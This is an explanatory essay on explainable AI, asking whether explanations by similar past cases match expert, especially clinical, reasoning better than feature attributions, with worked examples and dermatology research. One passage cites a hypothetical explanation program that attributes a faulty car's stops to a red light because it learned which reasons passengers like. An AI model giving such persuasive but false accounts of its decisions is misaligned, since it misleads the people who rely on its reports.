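# Do explanations by similar past cases match expert reasoning better than feature attribution?

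## What do similar-case explanations and feature attributions show?

Explainable artificial intelligence research tries to make the output of machine-learning models understandable to their users. A neural network turns an input, such as a set of blood results or an image of tissue, into a prediction through a very long series of numerical steps, and nobody can find a reason for the prediction by reading those steps. Researchers have therefore built methods that present an explanation alongside the prediction. A *similar-case explanation*, also called an example-based, exemplar or case-based explanation, shows past cases that resemble the present one, usually with their known outcomes. For example, it might show five earlier tumours similar to the present one, four of which proved malignant. A *feature attribution* gives each input feature, or each region of an image, a score for its contribution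 to the prediction.

Supporters of similar-case explanations often argue that they suit experts better because experts think in cases. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of over a hundred studies of AI for reading tissue slides, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) write that example-based methods "mirror routine clinical reasoning", in which a pathologist compares an ambiguous case with familiar reference cases. They cite no study for this claim. Attribution maps, in their view, show "where" and "how much" but not "why" in clinical terms. They also write that pathologists reason about concepts, such as the architecture of glands or the number of dividing cells, which are different from both remembered cases and highlighted pixels.

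Similar statements are common. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, call explanations by example natural and intuitive because people learn and reason from examples. Lai, Carton and Tan (2020), in *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, were more tentative. They knew of no experiment in which feature-attribution explanations had clearly improved people's decisions, except by making people trust a model that was more accurate than they were. They suggested that example-based explanations "may succeed where feature-based explanations fail" and called for experiments to test this.

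### Where the claim comes from

Reasoning from similar past cases is older than today's neural networks. In the early 1980s, Roger Schank and his students at Yale University worked on a theory of memory in which people understand a new situation by being reminded of an old one. They wrote programs based on it, including Janet Kolodner's CYRUS and Michael Lebowitz's IPP. Medical programs followed later in the decade, as did HYPO, which argued legal disputes from precedent, treating a past decision as a reason to decide a new case the same way. The approach became known as case-based reasoning. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza later described it as a cycle of four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise that solution where it does not fit, and retain the result as a new case.

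Researchers in case-based reasoning thus assumed from the start that it resembled human thought, well before anyone tested explanations on experts. Its advantage for explanation also seemed obvious, since a program that solves a problem from past cases can show those cases to the user. Nugent and Cunningham (2005) quote David Leake, who argued in 1996 that neural networks could not explain their decisions and that rule-based systems had to cite rules the user might not accept, whereas a case-based system could offer actual prior cases as "compelling support" for its conclusions. Nugent and Cunningham also point to evidence that people in some domains find cases more convincing than rules, but this evidence does not bear directly on feature attributions.

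Caruana, Kangarloo and colleagues (1999), in *Case-based explanation of non-case-based learning methods*, then extended the idea to models that do not reason from cases. They used a trained neural network or decision tree to measure which training cases were most similar to a new one, and showed those cases as the explanation. They recommended this for medicine, where training and practice make users good at interpreting cases. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, systematically surveyed 1,102 papers to trace the scattered literature on pairing a neural network with a case-based system that explains its predictions. They named these pairings twin systems.

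The twins omit part of what the original programs did. As Poché and colleagues note, the explanation is generally the output of the retrieval step alone. Any reuse or revision of the old solution is left to the user. Even a complete case-based system may do little of either. *CogCBR*, a 2026 paper on screening people's gait for neurodegenerative disease, compares the four-step cycle to how physicians recall earlier patients and adapt their previous assessments. Its system adapts cases by taking a vote among those retrieved, with nearer cases counting for more, because explicit adaptation rules are hard to elicit from clinicians. If much of the expertise lies in adapting an old case to a new patient, a list of similar patients reproduces only the beginning of the expert's reasoning.

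### How a system finds similar cases

Retrieval usually takes three steps. The system first converts the new input into an *embedding*, the list of numbers a model uses to represent an input. It then measures the distance between this embedding and that of every stored case, usually as Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the two lists at each position. Finally, it returns the nearest few cases with their outcomes. When the cases are images, engineers call this procedure content-based image retrieval (CBIR). For a small table of measurements, the system can skip the first step and compare the measurements directly.

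The simplest similar-case models predict from the same cases they show as the explanation. *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions*, a paper on clinical decisions in oncology, describes a model that takes a majority vote among the seven training cases nearest to a new case. It classed one mass as benign because four of the seven nearest cases were benign. Their average distance from the mass was 4.5 for all seven, compared with 10.2 for the training data as a whole. A doctor who sees the list learns that the seven cases were close to the new one and that one different vote would have changed the classification.

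Retrieved cases can include more information than a label. The system in *An unsupervised XAI framework for dementia detection with context enrichment* finds the ten participants most similar to the person being examined and, where data exist, shows how their scores on two standard clinical scales changed over up to six years of follow-up visits. A feature attribution does not include this information about what happened to other people.

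What a similar-case explanation shows depends on the space in which the system measures distance. Poché and colleagues explain that distance between raw inputs describes the data and gives little information about the model. To reflect the model, researchers measure distance in the network's last hidden layer, weight each feature by its importance to the network, or compare the feature attributions of two cases instead of the cases themselves. It is unclear which of these works best. A person may also misread why two cases were matched. If two objects are both red and round, for example, the viewer may assume that colour made them similar when the model matched them on shape. Where the training data are sparse, even the nearest case may be far from the one being explained.

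"Similar case" can cover three different selections from the data:

- *Nearest neighbours* are the stored cases at the smallest distance from the new input.
- *Prototypes* are cases that represent a class or a whole dataset well, and some networks compare each new input with a learned set of them.
- *Influential training examples* are those whose removal from the training data would most change the model or its prediction.

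An influential example need not resemble the input, and a prototype may be typical of its class without closely resembling the patient being assessed. For all three types of selection, someone has to decide how many cases to show. Influence methods rank the entire training set, but *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (2026) considers selections of 1, 5, 10 or 25 examples as sizes that a person can read.

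### How attribution methods assign scores

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a widely used attribution method. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for a given input and its average prediction, called the base value.

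To score one feature, start with some group of the other features and work out what the model would predict on average if it knew only their values. Then add the feature in question and note how far the prediction moves. Repeat this for every possible group, and take a weighted average of the movements. In symbols, the score of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

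where the sum runs over every group S that leaves out feature *i*, n is the number of features, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the model's expected prediction when it knows only the features in S. The fraction is less forbidding than it looks. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the members of S arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

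Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature scores, only Shapley values have three properties together: the scores and the base value add up to the prediction, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. With 20 features, calculating each score exactly means considering 524,288 groups of features, so in practice programs approximate the scores by sampling groups or fitting a regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys the approximation methods. Several of them assume that features vary independently, but clinical measurements often do not.

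The user sees a signed score for each feature, typically drawn as a bar showing how far the feature moves the prediction up or down from the base value. Innani and colleagues would use SHAP in pathology only for models whose inputs already mean something to a pathologist, such as cell densities or gland counts.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) produces a similar display by a different method. It makes many altered copies of the input, deleting words from a text or hiding patches of an image, and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to these predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The user sees the words or patches with their weights in the linear model.

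Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) measures how strongly an image network's score for a class, such as "tumour", responds to activity in an inner layer, and shows the result as a coarse heatmap over the image. Innani and colleagues caution that such gradient signals are correlational and vary with the scanner and the tissue stain. Testing whether a bright region drove the prediction requires altering the region and checking whether the prediction changes.

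### One patient, explained both ways

Suppose a hospital uses a model with two features, fever and age, to score how strongly a patient needs admission. Both features are standardised, so zero is the average and one unit is one standard deviation. The score is 0.6 × fever + 0.1 × age, so the baseline, which is the average patient's score, is zero. A new patient arrives with fever 2 and age 1. The hospital has two past cases on file.

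| | Fever | Age | What the hospital did | Squared distance from the new patient | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | 2 | 1 | not yet decided | – | 1.3 |
| Case A | 2 | 3 | admitted | 4 | 1.5 |
| Case B | 1 | 1 | sent home | 1 | 0.7 |

Adding fever first raises the score from 0 to 1.2, and age then adds 0.1. Each feature adds the same amount if age comes first, so the Shapley values are 1.2 for fever and 0.1 for age, which sum to the score of 1.3. Order matters when features interact. If the model also added 0.2 × fever × age, this patient's score would rise by another 0.4 that depends on both features together. The Shapley rule would split that 0.4 evenly, giving 1.4 for fever and 0.3 for age.

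The similar-case explanation shows the case on file that is nearest to the new patient. Case A has the same fever but differs by 2 in age, so its squared distance is 4. Case B has the same age but differs by 1 in fever, so its squared distance is 1. The screen therefore shows Case B, a patient whom the hospital sent home.

The feature attribution assigns nearly all of the high score to fever, while the nearest case suggests that this patient can leave. Both calculations are correct. They conflict because the distance weights a unit of age and a unit of fever equally, whereas the model gives fever six times the weight of age. A distance that gave fever enough extra weight would have returned case A.

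The attribution describes only the model's formula, while Case B shows what the hospital did with an actual patient. A doctor could reasonably treat that as evidence even without the model.

### Terms for judging an explanation

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities that researchers often confuse. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. *Plausibility* is how much the explanation convinces a person or resembles the reasons that person would give. In the hospital example, the attribution is completely faithful because the model is a plain sum and the scores are its terms. Case B is not faithful because the model never compared the patient with anyone, but a doctor might still find it more plausible than the attribution.

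The older literature on cases tends to favour plausibility. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation Ontology*, define a case-based explanation partly by its use of prior cases to give "compelling support for the system's conclusions", which is Leake's wording from 1996 almost unchanged. Under this definition, a case-based explanation is meant partly to persuade, whether or not the cases played any role in the prediction. Gomes, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Explainable AI*, likewise hold that an explanation for a domain expert must convince the expert that the model reaches its conclusion much as the expert would expect. They also recognise that a convincing explanation can be false. In their example, a faulty self-driving car stops whenever it rains, but a separate explanation program attributes the stop to a red light because it has learned which reasons passengers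 like.

A useful explanation also doesn't have to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with this system because they would distrust the odd-looking explanations, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. Still, *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between faithfulness and plausibility in explanations written by language models, though the sample was small and another language model, GPT-4o, rated the plausibility.

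*Over-reliance* means following an AI system's advice when it is wrong. Average accuracy can hide it. For example, a doctor might be right 70 per cent of the time alone, and a model 85 per cent of the time. An explanation that convinces the doctor to always agree with the model will raise the doctor's accuracy to 85 per cent, but the doctor will also follow every one of the model's errors. Lai and colleagues discounted gains that came only from greater trust in a better model for this reason.

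*Simulatability* is how well a person who has seen an explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs. In the usual test, people see an input and an explanation and guess the model's output without access to the model. A doctor who has seen the scores of 1.2 and 0.1 could make a fair guess about a patient of the same age with no fever. Seeing only cases A and B would not be enough, because the patient in case A is older and also has the higher fever, so the doctor couldn't tell whether the model responds to age or fever.

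## What would it mean for an explanation to match expert reasoning?

The claim that similar cases match expert reasoning could be about the explanation's form, its content, the process behind the judgement, or the effect on the expert who reads it. Innani and colleagues make a point about form when they compare retrieved slides with a pathologist's habit of consulting reference cases. The comparison does not show that the system retrieves the cases a pathologist would choose, that the model and the pathologist depend on the same signs, or that the slides help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

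### Four senses of "match"

An explanation matches in *form* when experts offer explanations of the same kind. A screen of past slides has the right form for a pathologist, even if the program picks them at random. But she would not have chosen random slides herself, her diagnosis does not depend on them, and they would not help her check the model's answer. Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, warn that examples have to help the user grasp a category or its boundary, and that randomly chosen ones may not help at all. They also describe research by Alam, who found that physicians often explain a diagnosis by giving a rationale. Copying this form did not bring the expected benefit in a simulated diagnosis system, where written rationales failed to make users more satisfied.

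An explanation matches expert reasoning in *content* when it picks out the cases or features an expert would pick. Suppose a program learns from radiologists' notes which findings they usually cite for pneumonia, and draws tall bars for those findings whenever a separate model predicts pneumonia. The chart matches in content, but radiologists do not explain themselves in bar charts, the model may have used something else, and the bars look the same whether the prediction is right or wrong.

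A match in *process* means that the expert's judgement and the model's depend on the same things. Suppose a property appraiser's valuations depend on the seller's asking price, although she would never give it as a reason, and a model's valuations do too. The explanation is a list of forty coefficients on coded variables, with the largest on the asking price. This list accurately describes what both sets of valuations depend on. But the appraiser would justify a valuation with sales of comparable houses, and the list doesn't help her check anything because she can't read the codes.

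An expert and a model can also depend on the same factors without reasoning in the same way. Suppose a doctor compares each patient with remembered patients, while a model adds up weighted scores. Their judgments could still depend on fever and age to the same degree, so this agreement would not show that either of them reasons from cases.

Finally, an explanation can have the same *effect* as a colleague's reasons by letting the expert check the answer. Suppose a screen shows a chest X-ray twice. The model gives a 90 per cent chance of pneumonia when the hospital's stamp is visible in the corner and 20 per cent when the stamp is masked. A radiologist can reject the prediction at once, even though no radiologist would explain a diagnosis this way, list the stamp among the signs of pneumonia, or rely on it. Explanations seem to be rarely useful in this way. Zhang, Lakkaraju and colleagues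 argue in *Position* that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate and then discard them.

### The reasons experts give and the causes of their judgements

The appraiser would cite comparable sales, but the asking price influences her valuation. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence of such gaps between stated reasons and actual influences. In one experiment, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the process that produced their judgement, so they name a plausible cause instead. Their report is accurate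 when that cause happens to be the real one.

Shoppers choosing stockings are not experts, so this result may not apply to pathologists. An expert who follows an explicit procedure, such as adding up points on a clinical scale, can presumably report it well. Self-reports are more doubtful for fast, practised judgements, such as recognising a tumour type at a glance, where reasoning from remembered cases seems most likely. Researchers have also compared judges' stated reasons with what influenced their decisions.

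Most tests of whether explanations resemble human reasoning use people's reports of their own reasoning. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes HateExplain, a benchmark in which annotators highlight the words that justify their decisions, and researchers score a model's explanation by its overlap with those words. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) draws on a study in which neurosurgeons rated how closely a heatmap matched their clinical judgement. Both measures compare the explanation with what people believe about their own reasons. To find what caused a judgement, an experimenter has to change the case and see whether the judgement changes, for example by giving different appraisers the same house with different asking prices.

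An explanation can therefore match the reasons an expert gives without matching what caused her judgment, or the reverse. A chart that credits the garden and the new kitchen would match the appraiser's account of her valuation, while a chart that credits the asking price would match what actually drove it. It isn't obvious which is the better target. A model shouldn't copy the appraiser's bias, and the reasons she gives may be closer to what appraisers think should count. But when an expert has a skill she can't put into words, her stated reasons will leave out much of what makes her good.

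### Model, explanation and expert

A hospital would like to know whether the model reasons as its doctors do. It can't observe this directly, so it has to infer it by checking both whether the explanation is faithful to the model and whether it resembles the doctors' reasoning. If the explanation accurately shows what the model used, and the doctors use the same things, then the model reasons as they do, at least in the respects the explanation covers.

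An explanation can be expert-like but unfaithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that this may be the worst case, because the judge would be making a legal decision based on reasons the model never used. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations of this kind increased 47 law students' trust in an unfair model for bail decisions.

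If an explanation is faithful but the model does not reason as the expert does, the explanation should look wrong. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a model that tells bees from flies highlights a flower in the picture, and a caption names the flower as the feature it used. Nobody would identify a bee by the flower, so the reader learns that the model relies on the background. A score based on overlap with the regions people mark would penalise this explanation, even though it reveals the model's fault. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects more generally that such scores compare the explanation with human knowledge that has no connection to the model, and that the model's true mechanism need not look plausible.

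A mismatch can have several causes, however. The model may have learned a spurious pattern, or a real one that experts have missed. The explanation method may also be at fault, a possibility that *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) attributes to Gilpin and colleagues. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a systematic review, points out that judging whether an explanation seems reasonable cannot distinguish a faulty model from a faulty explanation. An expert's surprise is evidence about the model only after a technical test has shown that the explanation is reasonably faithful.

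Even that may not be enough. A follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), examined text classifiers in which a selector highlights some of the words and a predictor receives only those words. Researchers had accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. But the selector could make the decision itself and encode it in its choice of highlights, for instance by highlighting the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to predict the classifier's decision from the positions of the highlights alone. On a news dataset where chance was 25 per cent, it was correct between 35 and 42 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier. The predictors could have used this information, but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the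 result doesn't prove that they did.

"Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution" concludes that an explanation has to be accurate in the sense in which its users will understand it, a property it calls aligned faithfulness. Explanations by similar cases can lack this property. A doctor who sees "similar patient: sent home" beside a prediction will probably assume that the model used that patient's case to make it. If the system retrieved the case afterwards, the list of similar cases may be correct and still mislead the doctor about how the model made the prediction.

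### Should an explanation aim to look right?

Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility should not be a goal when designing or choosing explanation methods, though it often is. They cite a systematic review of papers from 2014 to 2020 that proposed new methods. Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion. In their view, treating plausibility as a goal confuses explaining a model with making predictions. A model that predicts tumours should agree with a good human answer, but an explanation method, like a microscope, should show whatever the model is doing.

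The argument by Jin and colleagues applies even when explanations are faithful. If researchers keep the same model and choose, from several adequately faithful methods, the one whose explanations experts find most plausible, the explanations of the model's wrong predictions also become more plausible, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the model is right. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong prediction a misleading explanation.

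They also prove that, if plausibility is unrelated to correctness, a person and a model together cannot be more accurate than the better of the two alone. In the earlier example, the doctor is right 70 per cent of the time and the model 85 per cent. Suppose convincing explanations lead the doctor to accept 60 per cent of the model's answers, right and wrong alike, and she relies on her own judgement for the rest. Together they are right in 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 70 = 79 per cent of cases. Whatever share she accepts, the result is a weighted average of 70 and 85, so it cannot exceed 85.

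If she instead accepts 95 per cent of the model's right answers but only 40 per cent of its wrong ones, and her own judgement is still right 70 per cent of the time in both groups, overall accuracy rises to about 90 per cent. A second theorem gives the general conditions for such a gain, which require her to accept right answers sufficiently more often than wrong ones.

Real explanations probably do not allow this. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same group found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between explanations of right and wrong predictions. In another study, they tested 16 attribution methods on brain tumour scans and found correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4 between plausibility and the probability the model gave to the correct grade. Plausibility was therefore somewhat informative, but a doctor who relied on it would often be wrong.

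One argument for matching expert reasoning is that experts need reasons they can assess. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats plausibility as what lets doctors verify a model's decisions and spot its errors. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further and argues that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. Lai and colleagues hope that people who can examine the logic behind a prediction will recognise when the prediction is unreliable, but they suspect that people lack the intuitions to do this in tasks where the model discovers patterns unknown to them.

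Part of this dispute is about what "plausible" means. The captioned flower makes sense as an account of how a model might go wrong, but it is a bad reason to call something a bee. Useful explanations do need to make sense to the user, but they don't need to agree with what the user already believes about bees. Requiring agreement would remove the explanations that expose errors. Jin and colleagues accept that users judge plausibility when they check an answer, but object to maximising it regardless of whether the answer is right.

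So designers have good reason to explain predictions in terms an expert knows, but little reason to change the content of an explanation to win the expert's approval. With similar cases, designers might be tempted to show only past patients whose outcomes agree with the prediction. Doctors might well find those lists more convincing, but they would not see the disagreeing cases that could have made them reconsider the prediction.

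### Similar in what respect?

An argument by the philosopher Nelson Goodman blurs the contrast between explanations that show similar patients and explanations that show feature scores. In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), he argued that saying two things are similar has no definite meaning until someone specifies in what respects.

Counting shared properties does not show which things are more similar if, like Goodman, we treat every class of things as a property. Two things then share a property when they belong to the same class. In a world of *n* objects, a class that contains a given pair may include or leave out each of the remaining *n* − 2 objects, so every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties. In a world of ten patients, every pair shares exactly 256 properties, so by this count all pairs are equally similar.

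Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, discusses Satosi Watanabe's closely related "theorem of the ugly duckling" and considers its conclusion absurd. One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that only some classes correspond to real properties. Goodman considers counting only the important properties, but replies that importance varies with context and interest. A bystander at an airport may sort luggage by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about its weight and the owner about its destination. In another of his examples, one glass holds water, another holds colourless hydrochloric acid, and a third holds water coloured red with vegetable dye. The two colourless liquids look most alike, but for someone who is thirsty, the plain water and the red water are the similar pair.

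Psychologists have kept the notion of similarity and built this dependence into it. Amos Tversky's 1977 model adds up the features that two things share and subtracts those that only one has, with weights that can change with the context. He also found that similarity may depend on direction, since people judged North Korea more similar to China than China to North Korea. Euclidean distance cannot reproduce this because it is the same in both directions.

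In the earlier hospital example, the choice of respects changes which case is nearest. The model's score was 0.6 × fever + 0.1 × age, and Case B was the nearest with equal weights. If we instead multiply each difference by the model's coefficient before squaring it, Case A, which differs only by 2 in age, has a squared distance of (0.1 × 2)² = 0.04. Case B, which differs only by 1 in fever, has a squared distance of (0.6 × 1)² = 0.36, so Case A is now nearer than Case B.

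| | Difference in fever | Difference in age | Squared distance, equal weights | Squared distance, model's weights | What the hospital did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 | admitted |
| Case B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | sent home |

Case A is now the nearest, so the precedent has changed from "sent home" to "admitted", even though the patient, the files and the model are the same. Case A is nearest if the distance measure counts a unit of fever as more than twice a unit of age, and Case B is nearest if it counts it as less than twice.

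A similar-case explanation thus contains a judgement about which features matter and by how much. A list of cases normally leaves the reader to guess these weights, which an attribution would display. A doctor also has weights of her own, which complicates the idea that cases suit experts better. If she thinks a unit of age matters almost as much as a unit of fever, she will consider Case B the closest match, but a system that uses the model's weights will show her Case A. That mismatch could be informative, but only if she knows which weights the system used. Otherwise she may conclude that the model chose badly, or accept Case A without noticing that it describes a much older patient.

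### What a past case adds

A case can contain more information than a feature attribution. The file for Case A, for example, may record both the hospital's decision and whether the admission turned out to be necessary. The later outcome matters because "sent home" describes only a decision, which may have been a bad one.

A case file can also contain features that the model never received. Suppose the patient in Case A lived alone and had nobody to call for help. The doctor may realise that the hospital admitted that patient for this reason, and that the new patient has a family at home. Neither the distance nor the attribution could have included this difference. Goodman's objection is partly an advantage for the doctor, since she can compare the two patients in respects that the system's designers did not choose.

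Such information raises a different question of trust because it supports or undermines the recommendation without describing the model. The AI experts interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) discussed a similar problem with explanations written by generative models. One distinguished false statements from correct information that played no part in the original classification. Another feared that the risk increases as an explanation moves away from the model's numbers, because users no longer know where its content comes from. A past case has an advantage here if the doctor can open the record and check it. She still needs to know that the detail about living alone comes from the file and that the model's score would have been the same without it.

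## Do clinicians and other experts judge by remembered cases?

A similar-case explanation can match the process behind an expert's judgement only if experts judge by particular past cases. Outside law, most of the evidence comes from medical diagnosis, where researchers first looked for a general reasoning skill that set experts apart. In the 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University watched doctors and students examine standardised patients. Norman (2005) recounts in *Research in clinical reasoning* that they found no such skill. Everyone formed a few hypotheses within minutes and then gathered facts to test them. The experts' early hypotheses were better, but a person's success on one problem hardly predicted success on the next, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.3.

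Researchers then turned from how experts reason to what they know. Remembered cases seemed likely to be part of that knowledge because, by one estimate, a chess master remembers about 50,000 positions.

### A model of judging by remembered cases

In an *exemplar model*, people classify a new item by its similarity to individual items they remember. In a prototype model, they compare it with a mental average of each category instead. A widely used exemplar model is the generalized context model, which the psychologist Robert Nosofsky developed in the 1980s. It first turns the distance between the new item and each remembered item into a similarity:

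similarity = exp(−c × distance), where distance = Σ wₖ × |difference on feature k|

The weights wₖ represent how much attention the person gives to each feature, and they add up to 1. The constant c sets how fast similarity falls as distance grows. Psychologists call this sum of absolute differences the city-block distance, because it is how far someone would walk on a grid of streets. The model then gives the chance that the person chooses a category:

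chance of "admit" = summed similarity to the admitted patients ÷ summed similarity to all remembered patients

Consider again the patient with fever 2 and age 1, and a doctor who remembers only Case A and Case B. Case A, whom the hospital admitted, differs from the new patient by 2 in age. Case B, whom it sent home, differs by 1 in fever. With c = 1, the model gives these results:

| Attention to fever / age | Distance to Case A | Similarity to Case A | Distance to Case B | Similarity to Case B | Chance of "admit" |
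|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 38% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 67% |

The doctor has the same memories in both rows, and changing only her attention reverses which decision is more likely. An exemplar model therefore contains feature weights, as it must if Goodman is right that calling two cases similar means nothing until someone specifies in what respects.

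A feature attribution could describe a doctor who judges entirely by remembered cases. With the weights in the second row, the chance of admission would fall from 67 to 25 per cent if the new patient's fever were 1 instead of 2, but would rise only to 75 per cent if the patient's age were 3 instead of 1. A chart that credited mostly fever would fairly summarise what her decision depended on, although she never added up any scores.

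The model also differs from a screen that shows the nearest case. Suppose the doctor attends equally to both features and remembers a second admitted patient exactly like Case A. Case B is still the nearest, but the two admitted patients together outweigh it, and the chance of "admit" rises from 38 to 55 per cent. How much a single close case matters depends on c. With only the original two patients, equal attention and c = 5, the chance of "admit" is 8 per cent, because Case B far outweighs Case A.

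### Evidence from skin disorders

Comparing experts with novices can't easily show whether doctors judge by remembered cases. Norman points out that experts probably know more of everything in their field, including probabilities, disease mechanisms and past patients, so having more of one kind of knowledge doesn't show that they rely on it. He and his colleagues at McMaster avoided this problem by controlling which cases participants saw in a learning phase. Participants later diagnosed new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones.

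Brooks, Norman and Allen (1991), in *Role of Specific Similarity in a Medical Diagnostic Task*, reported three experiments with medical residents (doctors in specialist training) and general practitioners. Participants diagnosed a skin disorder better after seeing a case that looked similar than after seeing a dissimilar case of the same disease, so the earlier case did more than bring the disease to mind. The correct diagnosis was always among the choices, so failure to think of the disease's name couldn't explain the errors on dissimilar cases. The benefit of similarity also appeared when two weeks separated the earlier case from the test.

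Brooks and colleagues also varied how participants made their diagnoses, from giving a quick first impression to arguing for several diagnoses they were given before choosing one. The procedure made no difference to the effect of similarity, so careful deliberation apparently did not eliminate it.

In later experiments, according to Norman's review, similarity to an earlier case raised accuracy by about 40 per cent among residents and by 28 to 44 per cent among medical students. He does not say whether these are percentage points or relative increases.

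Seeing a slide once can help doctors diagnose it weeks later. In *Improvement in Medical Expertise Independent of Stable Knowledge*, Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1988) asked general practitioners to rate how typical slides were of a skin disorder. At least four weeks later, the same doctors diagnosed 32 slides, half of them new. Among typical slides, they misdiagnosed 31 per cent of those they had seen before and 46 per cent of the new ones. Among atypical slides, the error rates were 48 and 60 per cent. Because the old slides were the same pictures, this result shows that doctors remember individual images for weeks, but it is weaker evidence on whether seeing one patient helps them diagnose another.

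Norman and Brooks (1997), in *The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning*, estimated from their dermatology studies that similarity to a specific earlier case accounts for about 30 per cent of diagnosis, which leaves most of it to something else. The estimate doesn't measure how often dermatologists diagnose patients by remembering an earlier one, because the experimenters supplied the similar cases and ordinary practice may offer fewer close matches, or many more.

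They also found that dermatology experts could predict only 11 to 60 per cent of the errors their colleagues would make. This makes sense if errors come partly from each doctor's memories of past patients, which colleagues don't share. It also raises a difficulty for similar-case explanations, because participants in these experiments had seen the cases themselves, whereas a hospital's system would usually show a doctor somebody else's patients, whom she could compare with the new patient but not remember.

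### Why do experts still miss typical cases?

A rival account is that doctors learn which signs point to which disease and how much weight to give each one. Norman, Brooks and colleagues call this the independent cues model, and regression models of diagnosis rest on the same assumption. This account of expertise is the closest to feature attribution because it describes a judgement as a set of weighted signs.

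The independent cues model predicts that doctors master typical cases first, because those show more of the characteristic signs. The few errors that experts still make should therefore fall mainly on atypical cases. To test this, Norman, Brooks and colleagues showed 100 slides of 20 common skin conditions to six residents, six general practitioners and six dermatologists. The error rate fell from 44 per cent among residents to 33 per cent among general practitioners and 14.5 per cent among dermatologists. But the share of errors on typical slides, corrected for their smaller number, stayed about the same, at 40 per cent for residents, 42 per cent for general practitioners and 40 per cent for dermatologists.

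Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the experts' errors. Dermatologists took an average of 17.5 seconds when they were wrong and 7.7 seconds when they were right. They also made more errors on the slides that residents found difficult, which would be surprising if their attention had lapsed at random.

Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989), in *The Development of Expertise in Dermatology*, extended the comparison to medical students. Accuracy rose from 21 per cent among preclinical students to 87 per cent among dermatologists, who again made many of their errors on slides that residents found easy. They concluded that expertise in dermatology resembles rapid pattern recognition, not the mastery of complex rules, and that errors arise when a doctor confuses the present case with a similar earlier one.

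The finding is also hard to explain with a simple exemplar model, as the 1988 paper acknowledged. A dermatologist has presumably seen far more typical cases than atypical ones, so summed similarity should increasingly favour typical cases with experience. Norman, Brooks and colleagues suggested that which cases come to mind depends on context, such as the location of the lesion or the diagnoses the doctor has just made. This could explain the constant share, but they did not test it. The results for typical slides are therefore evidence against a simple account based on learned weights, but they do not establish that doctors use remembered cases instead. The stronger evidence for remembered cases comes from the experiments that controlled what people had seen.

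Nearly all of that evidence comes from one research group. Norman, Young and Brooks (2007), in *Non-analytical models of clinical reasoning*, conclude that doctors at every level, from novice to subspecialist, diagnose partly by similarity to a specific earlier case, but they say the studies they review are primarily their own. The evidence also focuses on skin disorders, which are unusually visual. A doctor who treats kidney failure using laboratory values may work quite differently.

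### Rules, scripts and causes

Outside medicine, remembered examples have influenced judgment less reliably. In an experiment by Scott Allen and Lee Brooks, people learned to sort drawings of imaginary animals into "Builders" and "Diggers" by a rule that always worked. A Builder had at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. People then saw new animals, each almost identical to one from training. They were slower or less accurate when the similar training animal belonged to the other category, even though they could have relied on the rule alone.

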